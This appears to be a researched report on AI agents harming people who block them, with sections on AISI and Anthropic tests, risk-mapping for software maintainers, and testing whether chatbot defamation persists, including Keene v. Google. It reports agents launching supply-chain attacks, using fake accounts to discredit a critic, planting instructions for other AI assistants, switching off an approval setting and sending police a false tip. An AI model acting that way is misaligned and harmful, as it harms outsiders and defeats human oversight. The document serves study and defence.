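In September 2026, AISI tested whether other models would do the same. It put agents in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The agents could target the fictional maintainers of outside software.

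The earliest results came out when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding reports that Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not address internet use and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited it.

AISI then made the simulation more realistic, and the rate went up. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, found that Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs. When they added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." to the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

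In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. The only reply it got was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written the message. An operator who leaves an agent unattended may therefore appear to have authorised an attack they know nothing about.

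Järviniemi and colleagues later reported results for eight models on 100 scenarios of this kind. The last column gives the main reason for not completing an attack, taken from each model's written reasoning.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
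| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's rate was zero, but it mostly stopped because it predicted the attack would fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further. Opus 4.8's rate was also zero, which may be too low because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

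The newest Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also far more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. AISI therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from better detection of tests.

In 89% of its runs, Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, which they were. If it attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, the test may exaggerate what it would do to a real maintainer. But its judgement on this was unreliable. It called one string fake for being 63 characters long instead of 64, when the string had 64. Mythos 5 had also called a real person simulated while trying to deceive them, so an agent may harm a real person even when it says its victim is imaginary.

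### Victims who held no approval

Agents have harmed some people and firms that had no power to approve or reject anything. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests. In all four, the agent was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The mistake resembles a chatbot confusing an accountant with an arsonist who shares her name, but it led to a break-in and deleted records rather than a false statement.

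In the Mythos 5 incident, 15 outside systems installed a malicious package the agent had published. The agent used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. The systems' owners had not refused the agent anything, and it probably had no information about most of them beforehand.

The rule about approval therefore works best when an agent needs a person to make a decision. When the agent needs access to a computer, a password or a place to run its code, the victim is whoever has one that it can reach. People can also become victims just because of their name.

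Opus 4.7's behaviour also supports the finding about prohibitions. In that run, the model went ahead with the attack even though it knew the company was real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

### Why deception is weak evidence about defamation

Hardly any of the acts in these tests involved publishing damaging statements. The blackmail scenario comes closest in content, because the affair was true within the fiction and exposing it would have hurt Johnson. But the threat was useful only while the affair stayed secret, so an agent whose threat succeeded would have had no reason to publish anything.

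In the AISI incident, the agent lied to the maintainer about who it was and what its code did. It did not need to lie about the maintainer to anyone else. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the episode as a failure of the model's alignment, and the company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", but the agent's statements provide much less basis for a defamation claim.

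Some of Astra's simulated attacks came closer to damaging someone's reputation. Souly and colleagues describe it using fake accounts to post comments that argued against accurate security reviews. If a reviewer's colleagues believed such comments, they might conclude that a careful reviewer was incompetent or had raised a false alarm. The reviewer would become a target for the same reason as the maintainer, because the warning was blocking the approval the agent needed.

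Agents can also make false reports when nobody is blocking them. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. Such a tip can throw suspicion on an innocent person, but it can be explained without assuming that the model targeted anyone to advance a goal.

These tests are relevant to damaging statements mainly because they suggest who the victim will be. An agent that needs someone's approval could deceive, threaten or publicly shame them, and the target would be the same in each case. Its choice of method probably depends on what is available. Johnson's affair made blackmail possible, and a maintainer who had not yet decided could still be deceived. Shambaugh had already said no and publicly explained why, so public pressure was one of the few options left.

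That explanation is a conjecture, and one detail of the AISI incident counts slightly against it. The agent had an obvious motive to discredit the outside developer who had exposed its code, but in Anthropic's account it invented a supporter for the change instead. None of these tests measured how often an agent that has been caught turns to smears.

### Why test rates don't apply to ordinary use

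The figures for Mythos 5 and its successor vary enormously between tests that set out to measure similar behaviour.

| Test | What counts | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's original exercise | Any unauthorised action against outsiders | 21% | No figure |
| Anthropic's replays from early in the AISI run | Beginning the attack | 83% | 0–13% (range for several newer models) |
| Anthropic's simulation based on the package incident | A severely harmful action | About 80% | About 30% |
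| AISI's 100 scenarios | Trying to deliver malicious code | 60% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5.1 scored about 30% in one simulation and 0.3% in another. The gap is partly due to different definitions of an attack, but more to differences between the scenarios. Because two groups of experts got such different results when trying to reproduce the same kind of incident, neither number is a sound estimate for an agent that answers a company's email.

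The researchers also chose situations where bad behaviour was likely. AISI's scenarios began after hours of failed attempts, and the software that generated them had guidance on what tends to provoke an attack. Most ordinary tasks have a legitimate solution, and in many of them no person blocks the agent.

Suppose an agent attacks a person in 30% of cases where that person blocks its only apparent route to success, and this situation arises in one of every 1,000 ordinary tasks. The agent would then make such attacks in 3 of every 10,000 tasks. Both starting numbers are invented. A test that stages this situation estimates only the 30%, and finding out how often the situation arises would require studying agents' real work.

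AISI and Anthropic had also switched off safety filters that normally accompany these models. Anthropic says the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, its publicly available model of the same class, would have flagged the attack on the maintainer immediately. An agent running on someone's own computer may lack such protection, depending on how the operator has set it up.

Other features of the tests lower the measured rates. Agents often ran out of time before reaching the maintainer, and Souly and colleagues note that longer runs could have produced more attacks. Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Because there are errors in both directions, these rates are hard to use even as upper limits.

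OpenAI's simulation of its own employees' programming tasks is closer to ordinary work. Gooding reports that Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. Her examples involve bypassing security controls and reading private messages without permission, rather than attacking someone's reputation. The same model tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of AISI's simulated runs, so the kind of task makes a large difference.

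Searches of old records give only a rough idea of how common serious incidents have been. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the four incidents it described in September, but no others as severe. This is only partly reassuring, because the transcripts came largely from training and testing, and most of those agents probably had no way to reach a real person. AISI had searched about 40,000 of its old transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

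Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems reasonable for break-ins, but it is less reassuring about attacks on reputations, because the agent that targeted Shambaugh was doing routine programming.

Rejected contributions could be used to estimate how often agents attack people who block them in ordinary work. GitHub, for example, could take every contribution from a known agent that a maintainer rejected in a given month and calculate how often the agent then wrote something hostile about that maintainer. This would miss agents posing as people and attacks published on other sites, but it would measure what happens to real reviewers who reject an agent's work.

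## How to work out in advance who stands in an agent's way

Nobody has measured how often agents attack people who reject their work, but it is usually possible to list who could reject an agent's work before it starts. The deployer and the project that receives the work should each make a list, because they know different things. The deployer knows the agent's task, tools and instructions, but may never have heard of the people who will judge its work. The project knows who its reviewers are, but Gooding points out that a maintainer will probably see neither the agent's original task nor its reasoning.

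### Making the list

The deployer should follow the task from start to finish and list every point where a person could refuse, delay, correct or switch off the agent. For an agent that fixes bugs in other people's software, these people could include the volunteer who sorts incoming requests, the maintainer who closes them, the moderator who bans the account and the deployer's own staff. Delay matters because an agent with a deadline or a limited computing budget can fail just by waiting.

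A project should list the decisions its members make about outsiders' work. It can't check what a visiting agent can do, so it should assume the agent can publish.

For each decision, the list should answer five questions:

- Who decides, and does one person make most of these decisions?
- Can the agent see that person's name?
- How much about the person is public, including old posts, employers and email addresses?
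- Can the agent publish or send messages?
- Does the agent have a legitimate way to appeal?

The person most exposed refuses many requests under their own name, has a long public record, and deals with agents that can publish.

Deployers can easily underestimate an agent's ability to send messages. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and one used it to send messages and files to real people through a file-transfer service. The deployer should list everything the connection allows, not only its intended use. Requiring a human to approve any post or message that discusses a named person is a simple precaution that would rarely slow down work such as fixing bugs.

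An appeal could be as simple as an address where the agent's operator can ask a second maintainer to review the decision. Offering one seems sensible, since an agent is less likely to break the rules if they allow it a next step, but no published test has compared agents with and without an appeal.

### Four exposed roles

The table gives typical answers, which vary between organisations.

| Role | Who decides | Name visible to the agent? | Public material | Ways to publish or send messages | Appeal | Evidence of targeting |
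|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software maintainer | Often one volunteer | Yes, beside the closed request | Years of code and discussion | Comments, blogs, email | Informal, to another maintainer | Two real cases, one during a test |
| Peer reviewer or journal editor | An editor, advised by reviewers | Usually only the editor's | Publications, employer | Email, blogs | A letter to the journal | Inference only |
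| Moderator | One person or a small group | Often only a username | Past posts and decisions | The site itself until a ban, then other sites | Often formal, but a ban may close it | One disputed case |
| Supervisor or evaluator | A manager or tester | If the agent can read internal messages | Less, but internal messages may reveal more | Work email and chat | Often only to the same person | Simulations only |

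The evidence is strongest for maintainers, because of the attack on Scott Shambaugh and the pressure on a maintainer during AISI's July exercise.

The moderators' case comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers discovered in early March 2026 that an account called TomWikiAssist, which had written several new articles, belonged to an AI agent. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, one editor blocked the account and asked some days later what it was for. After the agent answered, another editor posted a string of text designed to stop agents based on Claude.

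The string had worked once before, but this time the agent wrote a complaint accusing the editor of harassment and of calling it a slur ("clanker"). The block prevented it from filing the complaint formally, so it asked uninvolved editors to file it. After losing access to its own discussion page, it turned to its blog, where it complained of having been "interrogated about whether I was real enough" to have chosen its topics (quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*).

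The agent seems to have complained, with some basis, about the editor who tried to switch it off, not the one who blocked it. This is a good reason to list everyone who can stop an agent, not only those who can reject its work. The blog posts are weaker evidence of instrumental targeting. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that the operator said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. Later that month editors caught a second suspected agent, which simply stopped.

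The argument for including peer reviewers and journal editors rests on their resemblance to maintainers. An agent that submits a paper would normally see the name of the editor who rejected it but not the reviewers' names, so the editor is more exposed, even when the reviewers' objections led to the rejection. An agent might also guess who the reviewers were, as human authors do, and accuse the wrong academic.

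Supervisors and evaluators have faced blackmail only in simulations such as Anthropic's. In the closest real event, TomWikiAssist published what it said was its operator's full name. Publishing the name wasn't an attack, but it could have exposed an innocent person if the name had been wrong. Organisations can reduce the risk to their staff by keeping employees' private messages, and any plans to shut an agent down, out of mailboxes that agent can read.

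### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a project gets 1,000 submissions from agents each month and closes 600 of them. One maintainer handles 70% of the closures and so makes 420 refusals a month, while three colleagues make 60 each. Suppose also that one refusal in 10,000 leads an agent to attack whoever signed it. The busiest maintainer can then expect about one attack every two years:

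420 × 12 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.5 a year

| Who | Refusals a month | Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest maintainer now | 420 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Each colleague now | 60 | 0.07 | 7% |
| Each of the four if they share equally | 150 | 0.18 | 16% |
| The whole team, either way | 600 | 0.72 | 51% |

Sharing the closures equally cuts the busiest maintainer's risk by almost two-thirds and raises each colleague's risk to two and a half times its previous level. The total risk stays the same because the team still makes 600 refusals.

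Sharing could also shift some attacks to people who are less able to deal with them. In an interview with Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh says he was never afraid, but a newer volunteer might think an unhinged person had written such a post.

The team could instead post refusals from a shared account. The refusals would then not name anyone, but an agent could still pick a name from the project's public list of maintainers. It might well choose the most prominent person, who may have had nothing to do with the refusal.

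Anonymous refusals also make the maintainers less accountable. A contributor with a fair objection doesn't know whom to ask, and outsiders can't see that one maintainer rejects nearly every newcomer. The project can restore some accountability by keeping a private log of who made each decision and having a different maintainer hear appeals. Pseudonyms are another compromise, and many Wikipedia editors use them. Anyone can check what a username has done, while an attack on it is less likely to reach the person's employer.

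### How the example compares with real projects

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular software projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. They found 1,786 up to the end of July 2026, in 76 projects. Two projects accounted for about 42% of these pull requests, and the larger share was 454 in total. The invented project's 600 closures a month would therefore be extreme, though the study missed projects that don't use such labels.

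Maintainers closed 90% of these requests, bots closed about 6%, and the submitters withdrew the rest. GitHub's pages showed who had closed the request in all but nine cases. An agent can therefore nearly always find out who refused its work, unless a bot closed the request.

The people who submitted the requests protested in 4.1% of cases. Some questioned the decision or asked the maintainer to reopen the request, and others lashed out. At that rate, the busiest maintainer in the example would face about 17 protests a month.

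This is a poor estimate of how often agents attack people. Most protests fall far short of an attack, and humans probably wrote many of them. Shambaugh told Weiss in March that most slop still came from people using AI tools rather than from agents contributing on their own. Raskin and colleagues examined only the requests, so they could have missed hostile posts on other sites.

### Rules that require a responsible human

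Many projects now want a person to be responsible for anything an AI system submits. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) checked 1,000 popular projects and found that 118 had rules on AI contributions, 88 of which required a human to oversee the work. The makers of uv, a tool for managing Python software, go further and ban autonomous agents. By contrast, OpenClaw, whose software ran the agent that attacked Shambaugh, calls AI-written pull requests "first-class citizens".

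Projects adopted these rules mainly to save reviewers' time. CNCF's *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026) attributes the new policy at Kyverno, a cloud software project, to "the scaling limits of human attention". *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) studied 209 projects and found that the projects also wanted to keep contributors accountable and leave newcomers a way to learn. Penalties range from rejection to a permanent ban, and some projects state none.

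The rules assign responsibility slightly differently. Since September 1, the *LLM-Generated Contributions Policy* (2026) of DebOps, a set of server management tools, has required contributors to take full responsibility for their work. SciActive's *Human Contribution Policy* counts whoever started an agent as the contributor. That keeps people from treating the agent itself as the contributor, but a project still has to find the person who started it. Shambaugh told Weiss that identifying who operated the agent that attacked him would have required subpoenas to GitHub and then to an email provider.

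There is little evidence that such rules protect reviewers. The matplotlib rule kept the agent's code out but did not prevent the attack on Shambaugh, and may have prompted it.

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compared the policies of six open-source organisations. Only matplotlib and LLVM dealt explicitly with autonomous agents. Neither the six organisations' policies nor the laws and standards examined in the paper had a provision for an agent that attacks someone after a rejection. Manita and Amari caution that their comparison can't show whether a stricter policy would have prevented any incident.

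Projects can be slow to close gaps in their AI policies. The policy at SymPy, a mathematics library, covered people using AI but not agents acting alone. The agent that attacked Shambaugh submitted code there the same week, and Manita proposed an amendment the next day. SymPy closed the proposal without adopting it, and the matter was still unresolved on May 7.

### Limits on accounts

GitHub now lets a project limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. Requests from a user's AI agents count towards that user's limit, and trusted contributors can be exempt. Since August, organisations have been able to set one limit for all their projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

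Fewer submissions should mean fewer refusals and so a lower risk of attack. If a limit halved the submissions in the example, the busiest maintainer would refuse 210 a month and could expect an attack every four years.

The published evidence that pull request limits work consists of praise from maintainers. In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, a maintainer of AutoGPT says the limits have "helped us want to review pull requests again". GitHub chose these testimonials, none of which is about attacks, and gives no before-and-after figures.

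A limit on open requests also still allows many submissions, because closing one request lets its author open another. Half of the rejected requests in Raskin and colleagues' study were closed within about six and a half hours. If a project always took that long, an agent limited to one open request could submit about 110 a month. GitHub acknowledges that the limits also don't stop a user from sending requests to hundreds of projects at once.

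### When the list misses the victim

The list can fail if an agent is wrong about who controls its task. A diagram from AISI's technical report on the July exercise, which Willison reproduces, labels the open-source project "a mistaken target". The agent had found what looked like links between its clues and the project, including the domain of a maintainer's email address, according to 凤凰网's *糟糕，ChatGPT和Claude“攻击”真人了* (2026), a Chinese news report. When it later found what looked like a home network, it reasoned that the owner might be a contractor for the project and carried on.

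AISI could not have found these people by listing everyone with power over the exercise. The project's maintainers could have put themselves on their own list, but only if they had considered agents whose tasks had no real connection to their software.

An agent can also target someone who only influences the decision. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to help with, exposed the malicious code in that exercise. He had no power to approve or reject anything, but after he posted a warning, the agent used two fake accounts to insist publicly that he was wrong, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026).

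*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes one of the agent's replies, "I don't think your warning is fair", as addressed to a maintainer. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. Security experts interviewed by Reuters saw an attempt to discredit him, which is closer to a damaging statement than the pressure on the maintainer was.

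A project could protect people like Demir by taking security warnings privately. But his public warning also told everyone else considering the code that it was dangerous, and a maintainer could approve the change without having read a private report.

Finally, an agent may bypass the person. AISI's agent hid instructions where it expected other AI systems, including the maintainers' coding assistants, to read them. If an assistant had obeyed, the agent could have run its code without persuading anyone. Gooding reports that in OpenAI's simulation of its employees' work, GPT-6 Astra once turned off the setting that required approval for each action and then scheduled an automated job.

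An agent that can remove the approval step doesn't need to discredit the approver. It is then more likely to harm the people who own or use the system, so the deployer should also list every setting, password and tool that would let the agent act without permission, and the people who would be harmed if it did.

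## How to test whether a false claim about a person persists

A damaging claim persists if it keeps appearing after somebody first notices it. One saved answer that repeats a false claim is enough to show that the company hasn't fixed it, but showing that the claim is gone takes hundreds of answers. Even those leave more doubt than most people expect.

### Repeated questions, new versions and the web

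A false claim can persist because a model keeps generating it when people ask about the same person. To measure this, the tester asks about the person in many different wordings and records the share of answers that contain the claim. A false accusation might no longer appear when someone asks "Who is Jane Smith?" but still appear when someone asks for a short profile of her.

A false claim can also carry over to new model versions or appear in other companies' products. To check, the tester asks each version or product the same questions, on the same day if possible. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Sergii Grybniak alleges that Google's AI and Grok both overstated the case against him and continued to do so after he told the companies about the errors. Robby Starbuck alleges that false claims about him carried over from Bard to Google's later models. If two products make the same false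 claim, the errors may not be independent, because the products may run on the same model or read the same web page.

Finally, a claim can persist because chatbots retrieve it from the web. The tester asks each question with web search on and again with it off, and saves every page the answers cite. If the claim appears only with search on, and a cited page makes it, that page is the likely source. If no cited page makes the claim, the model has probably misread one of them. A claim that appears with search off comes from the model itself and could return whenever a search finds nothing useful.

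An article exposing a falsehood can become a source for it. In November 2024 Eugene Volokh wrote about an expert witness who had cited a nonexistent article on deepfakes in a court declaration. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Androids Dreaming of Electric Sheep* (2024) reports that within a week his colleague John Villasenor searched Google for the citation, and the AI Overview treated the article as real. One search can't show whether Google's AI took the citation from the declaration, from coverage of the mistake, or just from the search terms.

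### A sampling protocol

Suppose a chatbot has said that Jane Smith, an accountant in Leeds, went to prison for arson. That was true of another Jane Smith. The accountant complains, the company says it has fixed the problem, and she wants to check.

1. Write down the claim and decide what counts as a repeat before collecting any answers. "She has a conviction for arson" clearly counts, but the tester needs a rule for "she has faced legal difficulties".
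2. Write a fixed set of neutral questions like those that real people ask, about her job, her background or whether she is any good. Test leading questions separately.
3. Ask each question in a fresh session with memory off, and spread the sessions over several weeks. A search engine may store a summary and show it to everyone for a while, so 300 searches in one afternoon could amount to a single observation.
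4. Log the date, time, product, model version, language, location and search setting, and save the full answer with its links. Record refusals, error messages and searches that produced no AI summary as separate outcomes.
5. Ask the same questions about the arsonist, as a control.
6. Have someone who doesn't know which answers came before the fix decide which ones contain the claim.

The control helps to show what the company changed. If the chatbot still describes the arsonist correctly and no longer accuses the accountant, it probably now tells the two women apart. If it no longer mentions arson for either of them, the company may have added a filter, and the underlying model may still confuse them.

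### What 300 clean answers show

Suppose the tester collects 300 independent answers and none contains the claim. The true rate could still be above zero. If a fraction p of all answers contain the claim, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, known as the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

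For 300 answers this is about 1%. If people ask the chatbot about Smith 100,000 times a month, it could still give 1,000 false answers in that time.

| Clean answers | 95% upper bound | False answers still possible per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true number may well be zero. Very few accountants are the subject of 100,000 queries a month. At 50 queries a month, a 1% rate would mean one false answer every two months.

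The upper bound depends on whether refusals and missing summaries are counted. If Google shows an AI summary for only 100 of 300 searches, and none of the 100 repeats the false claim, the upper bound is 1% of searches but 3% of summaries.

The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, and answers to the same question tend to be alike. Suppose the tester asked 30 questions ten times each, and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.3, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The 300 answers are then worth only about 81 independent ones:

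300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 81

The upper bound rises to about 3.6%, or 3,600 false answers a month. A sample with no false answers gives no way to measure the correlation, because every result is the same. Asking 300 different questions once each is therefore safer than repeating 30 of them.

A clean result also applies only to the kinds of question tested. If 2% of the 100,000 monthly queries ask what Smith was convicted of, and the chatbot falsely accuses her in a fifth of its replies to them, a test using only neutral questions would miss 400 false answers a month.

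To judge whether a fix worked, the tester also needs a sample of answers from before it. Suppose six of 300 answers contained the claim before the fix and none of 300 did afterwards. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of all six falling in the first batch would be about 1.5%, so the improvement is probably real. If only one answer had contained the claim before the fix, the chance of it falling in the first batch would be 50%, and the clean second batch would be almost no evidence that the fix worked.

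Showing that a false claim persists takes far less work than showing that it is gone. If three of 300 answers still contain the claim after the company has announced a fix, the fix is incomplete. The best estimate is that 1% of answers contain the claim, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene's lawsuit alleges false statements over a longer period than most. In 1997 he pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy and was sentenced to ten years. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to gather evidence for the FBI inside prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Hall was eventually convicted, and Keene's conviction was expunged. Keene wrote a memoir, which Apple TV turned into the series *Black Bird*.

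Keene alleges that four of Google's AI Overviews contained false statements about him between May 24 and June 27, 2025. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) gives the searches that produced them.

| Search | What the AI Overview said about Keene |
|---|---|
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | He was serving life without parole for multiple convictions |
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | He was serving life without parole for murdering three women |
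| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | He had a conviction for drug trafficking |
| "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" | He was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina |

Hall is the one serving a life sentence, so Google's AI seems to have confused the informant with the man he informed on. Both searches were neutral ones that a curious viewer might type after watching the series.

Keene complained on May 27 and May 31, and again after June 27. He says Google apologised each time and blamed an error by its AI. The Butner statement appeared after the first two complaints, in reply to a different search. Google may have corrected the answer to the net worth search without correcting the underlying confusion, or it may equally have changed nothing. Its internal records could show which of these happened.

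The case moved from an Illinois state court to federal court in September 2025. That November, the two sides estimated that a trial would take about a week, according to the legal news service Mealey's (*Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues*, 2025). In January 2026, Google argued that because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not think AI Overviews convey facts (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026).

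Judge Thomas Durkin let most of the case go ahead on September 14, 2026. Keene said his lawyer's test searches had shown no disclaimer, and Durkin held that it was too early to settle that dispute. Google also argued that users could have checked the Wikipedia page the Overviews linked to. Durkin replied that many ordinary users would have no reason to. He thought the citation made the statements look more factual, because it suggested that Google was summarising a source.

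Google relied on Mark Walters's failed lawsuit against OpenAI, but Durkin found the circumstances quite different. The journalist in that case chose to use a chatbot, knew it made things up and saw several warnings. Someone typing "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google, Durkin wrote, "is seeking factual information, not AI work product".

The statement about drug trafficking did not go forward, which is unsurprising given Keene's guilty plea.

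Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, adding four statements from 2026. Bot Mutiny lists them:

- On June 15, an Overview said he was serving life without parole in Butner.
- On July 8, one called him a "successful drug/gun dealer".
- On September 27, one called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin".
- On September 28, one said he had received ten years for "a marijuana and weapons conspiracy".

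Keene says he never sold guns, never faced a weapons charge and was never a kingpin. He names people who he says saw the same or similar results. He must prove actual malice because the court treats him as a limited public figure. He argues that Google's failure to correct its AI over 17 months shows such malice. He seeks at least $2.5 million on the first page of the complaint and "$250.000.000" further on, without explaining the difference.

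The allegations span 16 months, from May 2025 to September 2026, but they don't all concern the same claim. The claim that Keene is serving a life sentence in Butner appears in June 2025 and again almost a year later, in nearly identical words. This is the best evidence in the complaint that a particular error persisted or came back. The three later statements exaggerate Keene's real drug conviction, which is a different mistake. A tester who defined the claim as "Keene is serving a life sentence" would count the June 2026 statement but none of the later ones.

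The dates also show only when someone saw and recorded a false answer, not whether the Butner claim appeared throughout the intervening year or in what share of searches. Three hundred searches a month, using the two original phrases and several others, would have produced far better evidence. Searches about Hall would have been a good control, since a life sentence is the right answer for him.

### Why a correction may not last

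A language model produces its answers from billions of numbers, called weights, and each weight affects its answers on many subjects. The model therefore has no false sentence that someone could delete, as an editor could on a website.

The two main approaches to this problem are model editing, which changes selected weights so that the model gives a different answer about a particular fact, and unlearning, which tries to make the model unable to produce the old answer. According to *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), both can fail by removing the old information incompletely or by damaging unrelated abilities.

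*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) surveys newer methods designed to limit the damage. One of them, AlphaEdit, allows only changes that should leave other facts alone. If W is a block of the model's weights and K holds the model's internal representations of the facts to preserve, AlphaEdit looks for a change Δ such that:

ΔK = 0, and so (W + Δ)K = WK

The altered weights then give the same output as before for everything in K. The average improvement over standard editing methods is 36.7%, according to the survey. The guarantee covers only the facts in K, which can't include every true fact about every person.

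Another method, WISE, stores edits in a separate memory and trains a router to send relevant questions there. This protects the rest of the model, but if the router doesn't send a reworded question there, the user presumably gets the old answer.

Rewording is a problem for unlearning too. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) argues that existing methods depend heavily on how the training examples express a fact, and often fail when a question expresses it differently. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that unlearning worked better when the model had learned a fact from several paraphrases, and that it was hard to remove one fact from a passage that contained several. News reports usually contain several facts. An article about Keene may also describe Hall's crimes, and a company would want to remove the false connection between Keene and those crimes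 without losing the true one.

A model may also retain related claims that imply the false one it no longer produces. For example, if its output still includes the date of Smith's release from prison, a reader will infer that she was imprisoned. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tests for this by mapping how facts are connected, and finds that ordinary tests overestimate how much a model has forgotten.

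Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can undo successful unlearning. Compression often involves quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, for example, rounding to the nearest tenth turns both values into 0.5 and erases the change. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that quantization can restore 80% or more of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. The effect is strongest when each weight has four bits, which allow 16 values, though it sometimes occurs with eight bits. QUAIL's own method makes larger changes so that they survive the rounding. A tester should therefore test the version that the public uses, since a company's results for the full-size model may not apply to it.

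A company could try to remove everything a model knows about a person, which is the subject of *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026). That would have some of the drawbacks of a name block. It might even make accusations more likely, if the model still recognized the name well enough to answer but had no accurate information left. Nobody seems to have tested this.

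For victims of confabulation, a more basic limitation of all this research is that it mostly concerns information a model learned from text, and an invented accusation may never have been in that text. When ChatGPT told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his sons, it probably had no stored fact that OpenAI could remove. OpenAI would have to change how readily the model generates unsupported claims about people on whom it has little information.

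The whole test is worth repeating after every major release, because a new version can correct a false claim or bring it back. A later version of ChatGPT correctly described Brian Hood as a whistleblower. But if a company edits one model and then trains its successor from scratch, the successor won't contain that edit, and the same training text can produce the same error.

Filters outside the model can keep working when the model is updated, but they miss rewordings. A rule that blocks "Keene" near "life sentence" would let through "Keene will die in prison". It would also block the true statement that Keene helped to convict a man now serving a life sentence.

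Publicity creates a further difficulty because reports of Keene's lawsuit put his name beside "serial killer" and "life sentence" many more times than before. The reports also explain that the claims are false, so a model that learns the correction along with the accusation should become more accurate. The risk of reinforcing the accusation is greatest for someone whose dispute gets a single short article that repeats it in the headline.

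### Complaints under data protection law

The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand corrections. This seems to suit victims of confabulation, since they don't have to prove lost income or malice. But the law is based on the assumption that an organisation can find the inaccurate record and change it.

In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about the figure but could not correct the date. In its March 2025 complaint about Holmen, noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model to stop producing inaccurate results. By then ChatGPT was searching the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb pointed out that the false information might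 still be in the model. Testing with search switched off would check for this directly.

Regulators' involvement doesn't guarantee a lasting fix, as Martin Bernklau found when Copilot's accusations returned within days.

Courts can order a company to stop repeating false claims, as a Munich court did for two publishers after Google failed to process their emailed complaint. According to ASIS International, the court reasoned that only Google could correct the system behind its summaries. An injunction gives the company a strong reason to keep checking, though it doesn't make the correction technically easier.

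### How persistence differs by source

The evidence for how long each source's claims last is uneven, and some of it comes only from lawsuits.

| Source | Shown or alleged in a real case | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | The same claim can return months later (alleged by Keene, and by Starbuck against Meta) | It can return for as long as people ask and the cause remains |
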